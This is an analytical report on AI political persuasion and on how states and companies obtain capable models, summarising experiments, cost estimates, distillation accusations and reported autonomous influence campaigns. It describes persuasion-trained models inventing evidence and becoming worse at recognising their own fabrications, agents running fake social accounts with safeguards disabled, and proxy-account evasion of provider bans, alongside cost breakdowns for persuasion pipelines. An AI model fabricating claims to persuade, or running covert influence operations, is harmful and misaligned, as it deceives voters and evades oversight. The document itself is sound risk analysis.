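The 21-point and 1-point figures come from the same experiment, which drew voters from one pool and tested one issue. The gap between laboratory and field therefore can't simply be the result of different countries, samples or topics.

The most obvious difference between an experiment and a real campaign is attention. An experimenter can pay someone to concentrate for 14 minutes, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on that person's phone. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while even very good messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. That would usually give an average message with a huge audience more influence than a brilliant one with a typical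 audience. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part.

People must also be willing to talk about politics with AI assistants, which they mostly use for other things. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. The people who bring up politics are probably those who follow it most closely, and they tend to be the hardest to sway.

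Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, or that it is trying to persuade, seems to matter less than one might think, at least once a conversation has started. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the same chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI. Participants in the basic income experiment could readily tell that the open conversation was an attempt to persuade them, yet it worked ten times as well as the hidden one. Disclosure may have more effect on whether people start a conversation or stay in it, since people taking a paid survey have a reason to finish that others lack.

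The effect of competing messages is harder to assess. In the main experiments, each participant heard from one persuader arguing one side. During an election or a crisis between two countries, people also hear from opponents, journalists and relatives, and opponents can use the same models. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. That is encouraging, but the correction has to reach the same people, and nobody has measured how much of the effect remains when two capable chatbots argue opposite sides to the same voter.

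The effects of persuasion also fade. In a pilot before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. Decay also biased the main comparison slightly against hidden persuasion, because people answered questions immediately after the open conversation but often many days after the last hidden argument. Among participants who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. These people were not a random group, so that figure is only suggestive.

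Repetition could in principle make up for decay. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that measuring how repeated exposures add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no sign of a growing effect, but two months of brief remarks are a weak test of what years of daily conversation might do.

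### What low participation does to a large effect

The effect of AI persuasion on a population is the average effect on each person who takes part, multiplied by the share of people who take part. The number of votes a chatbot gains therefore depends on how many people use it as well as how persuasive it is. Suppose a chatbot wins over 10 per cent of the people who talk to it in a town of 10,000 voters. If every voter talks to it, it gains 1,000 votes. If only 1 per cent do, it gains ten votes, or 0.1 per cent of the town, and that falls to five if half of those people have changed their minds back by election day.

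Chen and colleagues estimated how many people would talk to a chatbot by advertising one on Meta's platforms and offering $1 to take part. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If support for the chatbot's position were still 5 percentage points higher among those people several weeks later, it would gain about 57,000 votes, or roughly four for every 10,000 adults who saw the advertisement. This estimate is probably too high, because people may trust an advertisement from a university more than one from a stranger, and because the calculation assumes that the chatbot persuades people who respond to an advertisement as well as it persuaded paid survey-takers.

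The researchers also put the cost at $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for video advertisements. But their assumptions favoured the chatbot, because they assumed it would have the full effect measured in their survey, while advertisements would have only 1 per cent of their measured effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

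### A foreign operation and a daily assistant

The participation figures matter most for a foreign government trying to sway a whole electorate, because it usually starts with no audience and must persuade strangers to talk. It can avoid this problem by publishing posts, which people may read without agreeing to anything, but posts are less persuasive. In a British study of more than 42,000 people that Simon describes, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than single messages, so a post would have about two-thirds of a conversation's effect on anyone who read it.

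The comparison with debaters and canvassers matters more when the targets are few. An operator who wants to win over 200 journalists, officials or party organisers can spend weeks getting each conversation started, and would then benefit from an AI that argues better than a professional. These targets might well be harder to persuade than paid survey-takers, and none of the experiments included them. The petition study is more relevant to an operator who already has sympathisers and wants them to act.

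The basic income experiment is the most relevant one for an assistant that people consult every day. The assistant's owner already has the audience that a foreign operation lacks, and can change its answers to all users at once. If hidden persuasion shifted votes by 1 percentage point, an assistant used by 20 million voters could change 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Only whoever controls the assistant has this power, so a foreign government would have to use it through a company that has users in the target country.

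Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, some sign of it should have appeared by now. This is a fair argument against effects of 20 percentage points, but a much weaker one against an effect of 1 point, which would look much like a normal election swing. Auditors would have a better chance of detecting it by asking an AI assistant the same questions every month and checking whether its answers had begun to favor one side.

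## Does strong persuasion need the largest models or private data?

Anyone who doesn't own a popular AI assistant has to find an audience and needs a model good enough to persuade it. If only the largest models were good enough, the few companies able to train them could keep AI persuasion scarce. If persuasion required detailed private records, the platforms that hold them would have the advantage. The largest experiment on both questions found that neither model size nor private data matters very much. A small model gained more from a system trained to pick persuasive replies, although that system relied on a strong closed model and tens of thousands of conversations with real people.

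### What size adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, run from December 2024 to May 2025. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, and the experiments used the same before-and-after ratings as the later contest with debaters. The conversations covered 707 political issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

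The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The largest were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which took more than 10,000 times as much computation to train. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.1. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, comes in versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger version took about 50 times as much computation to train, but on this trend, it should be only 2.7 points more persuasive.

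The trend was clearest among open-weight models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained using their own undisclosed methods. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, even though outside estimates suggest Grok 3 took about 12 times as much computation to train as GPT-4o.

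An earlier version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, had an effect of only 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the March version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, because the two versions are thought to be the same size. This is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI has not said what it changed.

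Restricting advanced chips would therefore be a weak way to limit a rival's persuasion capability. On this trend, a country with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would be about 3 points behind, and it could close that gap with better post-training or by downloading someone else's model.

### Choosing among twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They began by training the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that the models would imitate what had worked. This made the models' claims more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion.

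The second method, which used a reward model, worked much better. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies. The reward model used the conversation so far to predict how much each draft would shift the person's opinion, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This method made the conversations more persuasive by selecting among the chatbot's replies, without changing the chatbot itself.

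This selection added 2.3 points for the two Llama models together. The 8-billion-parameter version, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' own finished models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to help much.

In University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can be tuned to match massive proprietary ones, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The small model matched one version of GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version was nearly 3 points ahead. The small model also relied on a version of GPT-4o as the reward model that picked its replies.

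### What the small model borrowed

The researchers built the reward model by using OpenAI's paid customisation service to train GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. So someone copying the method would need both a capable model to do the scoring and a large record of how real people responded.

Such a record of conversations is not very expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues paid about $2.39 for each conversation with a survey-taker. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000, which is a lot for an activist group but trivial for a government. It is also far below the $100 million that Beth Barnes imagined spending on such data in 2021. But somebody has to organise the collection, and those who have done it may not share the data. After the 2026 contest between AI and expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues released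 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest, partly for privacy and partly because transcripts marked with their persuasive effects could be used to train persuasion models.

Researchers have since tried to do without one or both of these ingredients. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arguments from a public Anthropic dataset. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. The trained model's texts shifted opinion by an average of 0.178 on the study's scale, compared with 0.055 for texts from GPT-4. The comparison is weak evidence that small models can outperform large ones, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its texts did no better than neutral ones in this study, although many other experiments have found it persuasive. The team also had not registered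 its analysis plan in advance, and it measured opinions only immediately after reading. Still, the result suggests that a small team with public data can make an open model more persuasive, at least in writing.

Another approach uses simulated listeners instead of human ones. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built from the records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to convince another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. Both models were open-weight, and the prosecutors had only 4 billion or 8 billion parameters. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10 per cent, the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that probability by 37 percentage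 points before training and 86 after.

If training of this kind also worked on people, an operator would need neither a closed model nor human data, but there are good reasons to doubt that it transfers fully. The prosecutors learned to tell the juror explicitly to update its belief, which may work on a language model but would sound odd to a person. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) also reports gains with simulated users and leaves tests on real ones to future work. The same doubt applies to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters were among the best at changing another AI's vote. These experiments show that small models can learn to persuade other models, but their effect on people still needs to be tested.

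### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have worried about, made AI only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods. In the first, they gave the chatbot a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations accompanied by those details and others, including age, gender, education, party and political knowledge. In the third, they gave the same details to the reward model so that it could pick the reply best suited to that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as 1 point.

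One probable reason is that a chatbot can tailor its arguments to what a person says during the conversation. Someone who objects to a policy because of its cost will usually say so, and the chatbot can then address cost without anyone having bought data about them. Personal data might therefore add more to a leaflet or a post, which can't be adjusted in response to the reader.

The wider evidence is mixed, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, who found in 2025 that GPT-4 with personal information about someone had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading them than a human without it. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of using an AI. They could not reproduce a large gain, but they personalised every AI-written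 text in their study, so they had no unpersonalised AI text for comparison.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a neutral assistant that knew nothing about its users persuaded them at least as well as any tailored version. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Bought or stolen records are often out of date, so an operator who relies on them could be less persuasive than one with no records.

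None of these experiments used the behavioural records that platforms collect. Such records might add more than a questionnaire does, but nobody has published evidence that they do. Private data can also help an operator find people who are undecided or already sympathetic, and it may help keep an audience. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which users preferred replies from a model trained on users' preferences to those from an unpersonalised model. Such personalisation would help a company keep its users even if it made no single argument more convincing.

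### More claims, more of them false

The easiest improvement that Hackenburg and colleagues found was to change the chatbot's instructions. They tried eight sets, including ones that told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most successful set told it to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and drawing people out both did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

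This advice doesn't work for every model. When Chen and colleagues gave the same fact-heavy instructions to the leading models of August 2025, the persuasive effects of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 changed little, while that of GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. An operator can find this out with a small trial, though, and trying different instructions costs almost nothing.

The more persuasive settings also produced more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the model was instructed to use facts. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In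 the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the average persuasive effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded no better. A model that has to produce 20 or more claims in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones. Wei and colleagues found a much stronger link in their courtroom game, where inventing evidence was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Against stubborn jurors, the prosecutors' fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked about them. Penalising dishonest tactics during training reduced the problem but made the prosecutors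 somewhat less persuasive.

This trade-off restrains some users more than others. A health ministry or a large AI company has a reputation to lose if its chatbot invents statistics. An influence operation that hides behind fake accounts has much less to lose, so it can choose the most persuasive settings and accept the errors.

### Do the models of 2026 change this?

Newer models are far better than those in the 2025 experiments at mathematics, programming and long tasks, but their lead in persuasion is smaller. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of about 13 points for a group of leading models, all using the fact-heavy instructions. The best version of GPT-4o had already reached nearly 12 in early 2025. The experiments used different issues, so the comparison is rough, but persuasion has clearly improved much more slowly than mathematical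 ability. The AI's advantage over the debaters also came mostly from writing more and faster, which a small model can do too.

The leading models don't differ much from one another either. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found effects on the immigration question ranging from 18.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second, though it was smaller and cheaper than Google's best model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five leading models steered shoppers towards sponsored products, with no significant differences between them.

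The most useful recent comparison of an open model with a closed one is a side experiment in the study of hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues asked paid survey-takers to discuss basic income with either the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. This makes the open model about two-thirds as persuasive, but the margins of error are wide, and the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The researchers had given DeepSeek no special training in persuasion. It is much too big for a laptop, but any organisation that can rent a few powerful servers can run it.

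A closed model may therefore still be the most persuasive, but an operator may choose an open one anyway. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that professional operations may prefer to run small open models on their own machines to avoid being detected and banned. He also thinks that the invented persona behind an account matters more than the choice of model, though he offers little evidence for this in the article. His reasoning about detection is sound, since an operator who would otherwise lose the whole campaign could find it worthwhile to give up a third of the persuasive effect.

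### What a conversation costs

Running an open model costs so little that computing hardly limits anyone. In a typical seven-turn conversation in the second study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot wrote 757 words and the person wrote 68. Hosting companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the chatbot's replies come to about 1,000 tokens. Before each reply, the model also has to process its instructions and the conversation so far, which adds about 7,000 tokens if the instructions are 500 tokens long. Prices vary by model and host, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, the whole conversation would cost 0.8 cents.

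Drafting twelve replies at every turn raises the total to about 96,000 tokens, and a reward model must process about as many again to score them. If both models cost the same per token, the conversation now costs about 19 cents. Efficient software could reduce this cost by not processing the same text twelve times.

The effect also has to last. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained. The table is based on the assumptions that 40 per cent also remains for the small Llama model and that an open reward model would work as well as the one built from GPT-4o. A "lasting point" is a one-point shift in one person's opinion that is still there a month later. The cost per listener is what Chen and colleagues paid through the survey website Prolific, and it excludes computing costs.

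| | One draft per turn | Twelve drafts per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per conversation | $0.008 | $0.19 |
| Recruiting one listener | $2.34 | $2.34 |
| Immediate shift | 6 points | 9 points |
| Shift after a month | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Computing per lasting point | $0.003 | $0.05 |
| Total cost per lasting point | $0.98 | $0.70 |

Writing twelve drafts takes 24 times as much computing as writing one, but it makes the campaign cheaper overall, because recruiting listeners is the main expense and each listener's opinion shifts further. Even with twelve drafts, computing would cost more than recruiting only if the price of tokens rose above $12 per million. Every estimate of the cost per lasting point rises over a longer period, since the 2026 follow-up found that only about 15 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

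The table excludes the roughly $135,000 cost of collecting training data for the reward model. Selection saves about $1 per conversation compared with getting the same lasting effect from single drafts, so it would take about 135,000 conversations to recover that cost. A government could plan for that many, but a small group would do better to skip the reward model, write good instructions and accept a slightly weaker chatbot.

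### Listeners cost more than computing

Published campaign costs also show that recruiting people costs far more than running the model. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run a closed Claude model. They first recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered users no payment, spending $199.74 for 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the model. Offering people $1 brought the total down to $2.64 per conversation, and Prolific was cheapest at $2.39. Computing was at most about 2 per cent of the total. In their 2026 study in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues paid listeners about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost £2.80 in wages before any fees.

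If the effect is a lasting 5 points, as Chen and colleagues assumed, each American vote costs $74 through unpaid advertisements, $53 through paid ones and $48 through Prolific. Free computing would have lowered the $74 only to $73. But a chatbot that was 50% more persuasive would lower the Prolific cost from $48 to about $34, even after paying 19 cents for twelve drafts per turn.

The estimate of $100 per vote for video advertising combines a very low guess about how well advertisements work with a high price of $50 per thousand viewings, which campaign professionals reported from the 2024 American election. Google's own figures for the same kind of advertisement were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand. At those prices, video advertising would cost roughly $5 to $16 per vote even with the low guess, well below the chatbot's cost per vote.

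The number of people who can be recruited cheaply is also limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and conversations with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. That many conversations would be too few to justify the cost of the reward model's training data. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain about 21,000 votes even on the researchers' pessimistic assumption.

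These costs fall mainly on outsiders. A political party that can message its own supporters for almost nothing could use an open model to hold a million conversations for about $8,000 (0.8 cents each), if a million people were willing to talk.

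## How do capable models reach other states and companies?

A party or ministry that wants to hold a million conversations with voters needs a model. Very few organisations outside the United States and China have trained one that ranks near the top. The rest can download a model, rent one under a false name, train a copy on a rival model's answers, or pay for a national one.

### Downloading a model

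In late 2026 the strongest model anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. It overtook models from two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. American companies also publish weights, including Amazon with its model Ergo.

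Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on how the lag is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post based on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This suggests that public tests make the gap look smaller than it is, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

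The gap also changes quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, presumably because American companies had since released stronger ones. Over a longer period, open models have clearly gained ground. On SemiAnalysis's combined measure, Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was almost level with GPT-4o.

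Even the longest of these lags makes little difference to persuasion, because the best chatbots have become only slightly more persuasive since early 2025. Lags matter more for AI agents, whose ability to carry out long tasks unsupervised has improved much faster.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but even at half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.5 terabytes, roughly 50 to 100 times the memory of an ordinary laptop. An operator without the hardware to run it can download a smaller model or rent Kimi from Moonshot for about 2.4 cents per typical seven-turn conversation, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

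A downloaded model also carries whatever political slant its developer gave it. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026), an opinion piece from the Vanderbilt team that studied GoLaxy's files, warns that this will be the largest influence operation in history, and that "the world will download it". That seems overstated, because Moonshot can't alter a copy on someone else's server, and whoever runs that copy can retrain it. The owner of a hosted assistant, by contrast, can change its answers for every user overnight. A slant in a downloaded model could still spread widely if thousands of companies built products on it without checking it for bias.

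Governments could block this route only for future models, since every existing copy would stay in use.

### Renting a closed model through a middleman

American developers don't sell to everyone. Anthropic, for example, treats China, Russia and Iran as unsupported countries. Customers there can still reach its models through a proxy service, which opens thousands of accounts under false identities, often pays with fake or stolen cards, and forwards its customers' requests.

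Proxy services are hard to shut down because each account is disposable. Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send Claude almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, or about 56 per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary user. Alibaba, another Chinese technology company, had a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, parts of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

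Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban all of those accounts together. It can also require users to prove their identity if it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. These measures probably raise the price of disguised access, but resellers can still borrow or steal the accounts of legitimate customers.

Renting access to a closed model gives the customer everything the model can do without the hardware, as long as the account stays open and the safeguards don't block the request. That can be enough for a serious campaign. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT and fake journalists to plant propaganda in news outlets. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity.

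When a government uses a model hosted by a supplier, the supplier can read what it sends. Even users who avoid American models may have their requests sent to an American company. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic also says DeepSeek did the same with requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Such cases give intelligence services good reason to run models on their own machines.

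An operator can also rent a closed model for the difficult work and use an open one for the rest. The consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant's account therefore did not affect the system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). An influence contractor could likewise have a frontier model write its software and plan its campaign, then continue the operation after losing the account.

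### Copying a model through its answers

A company that wants its own model can use rented access for distillation, training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models all the time, because it costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly with Claude, and since February 2026 it has accused seven Chinese ones. It published counts for five of them, each a minimum:

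| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover very different periods, so daily averages are a better comparison. DeepSeek copied more than three times as fast as Moonshot, although its total is smaller.

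The Alibaba figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement that traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It is less certain what the exchanges contributed to Alibaba's models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to improve versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen model. But Qwen 3.5 came out on 15 February (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*), so exchanges from May to July can't have helped its first release. Either Alibaba had been copying Claude earlier in the year, or only later updates to Qwen 3.5 benefited.

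The remaining two companies used middlemen in other ways. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service was meant to collect customers' conversations as training data.

Anthropic competes with all these companies and is the only source for the counts. The Next Web reports that American intelligence agencies have issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies, and that Beijing rejects the accusations. According to She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of its original architecture, not because it copied existing models. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can design a new architecture and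 still train it partly on Claude's answers. The reply also doesn't address the claim that Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude.

The timing of Chinese releases is a rough test of whether Chinese companies depended on copying. She notes that they released little of importance for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, which many people took as a sign that they did. She regards Kimi K3.1 Pro as the counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model anyway. But Moonshot built it on the model it released in July and could have used answers collected before the defences tightened. A completely new model that did well without access to Claude would be much better evidence that Chinese companies don't depend on copying.

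The accused companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic has found that a distilled model can also gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects. The distilled model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. It is unclear whether it inherits persuasiveness, since the Llama models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to imitate persuasive conversations became little more persuasive. A government that runs influence operations would probably benefit more from the copied ability to complete long tasks, because agents could do work that now needs staff.

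Anthropic's main technical defence is to show users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. It has also built software to detect and block large-scale copying. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder copying. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards against hacking made the attempts less effective. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less well protected. One developer's defences may therefore only lead copiers to use another developer's models.

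A middle power that wants a capable model doesn't need to do any of this itself. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish model weights, so if they did learn from Claude, anyone who downloads their models gets part of the benefit for free.

### Building or licensing a national model

A government that doesn't trust American suppliers or downloadable Chinese models can support a developer at home. Raschka's survey of open-weight releases in early 2026 includes Tiny Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, and two models from the Indian company Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger Sarvam model is about one twenty-ninth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its smaller size would be a much bigger disadvantage in mathematics than in persuasion. The Llama model that matched one version of GPT-4o, with the help of a reward model, had only 8 billion parameters.

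A national model offers independence and, if its makers choose the training text well, a better command of local languages. Most of the large persuasion experiments took place in the United States and Britain, so they don't show how well a Chinese or American model would argue in Tamil or Hausa. A home-grown model might have its greatest advantage in such languages. The main obstacles are getting enough chips, skilled engineers and money, though a government with modest aims could further train a downloaded model instead of building one from scratch.

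A government could also license a closed model and run it in a domestic data centre. This would give officials legal access to a frontier model, but the supplier's control would depend on the contract and on who ran the servers. If the supplier could inspect requests and withdraw the model, the government would be in much the same position as any other paying customer. Because the contract names the customer, a licence is less suitable for an agency that wants to hide its role in a neighbour's election than for a health ministry that wants to promote vaccines.

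### Agents running on Chinese models

Downloading has produced the most striking campaigns of any route so far. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation published on 18 September, describes operations by Iran, China and two Israeli companies. American officials and security researchers told the newspaper that the operators had built AI agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

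Frenkel and colleagues report that in most of these cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards against this kind of use. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told them that open models allow a new level of autonomy because no company can shut them down.

Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and worried most about the Iranian one. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared popular memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and gained nearly 80,000 followers. The Pentagon's accounts during the pandemic had a following of roughly the same order of magnitude, but soldiers and contractors had to run them. Some of the Iranian accounts' followers may have been fake, and a follower count doesn't measure whether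 anyone changed their mind.

One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker that the United States has blacklisted. Over the summer, IntelEye's agents replied to posts about the Israeli election due in October and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. An American security official said the agents had created thousands of accounts.

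IntelEye describes its work differently. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents running on a DeepSeek model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, without much success.

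The public evidence doesn't settle which version is right. Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument or make the accounts look authentic. Even if it was research, the agents joined real discussions before an election, and the people they replied to had no way of knowing they were agents. Sellek's description also bears on how independent the agents were. If IntelEye bought the accounts, people did one of the hardest parts of the job.

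IntelEye got a capable open model for free, but it still had to pay for accounts, and nine in ten of them failed. People with knowledge of the campaigns described them all as crude. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University nevertheless expects such campaigns to become more common, because agents can work at scale and pass as human users.

### What closed models still offer

Closed models are probably still somewhat more persuasive than open ones, as the comparison of DeepSeek with Claude suggested, but the two may differ more in reliability. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says closed models tend to be "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. This fits with open models' longer lag on private tests.

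Reliability matters little to an operator who checks a few hundred posts by hand, but much more for agents that work alone. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. A closed model with a slightly lower error rate could therefore run a campaign that an open model could not, at least until the open model caught up a few months later.

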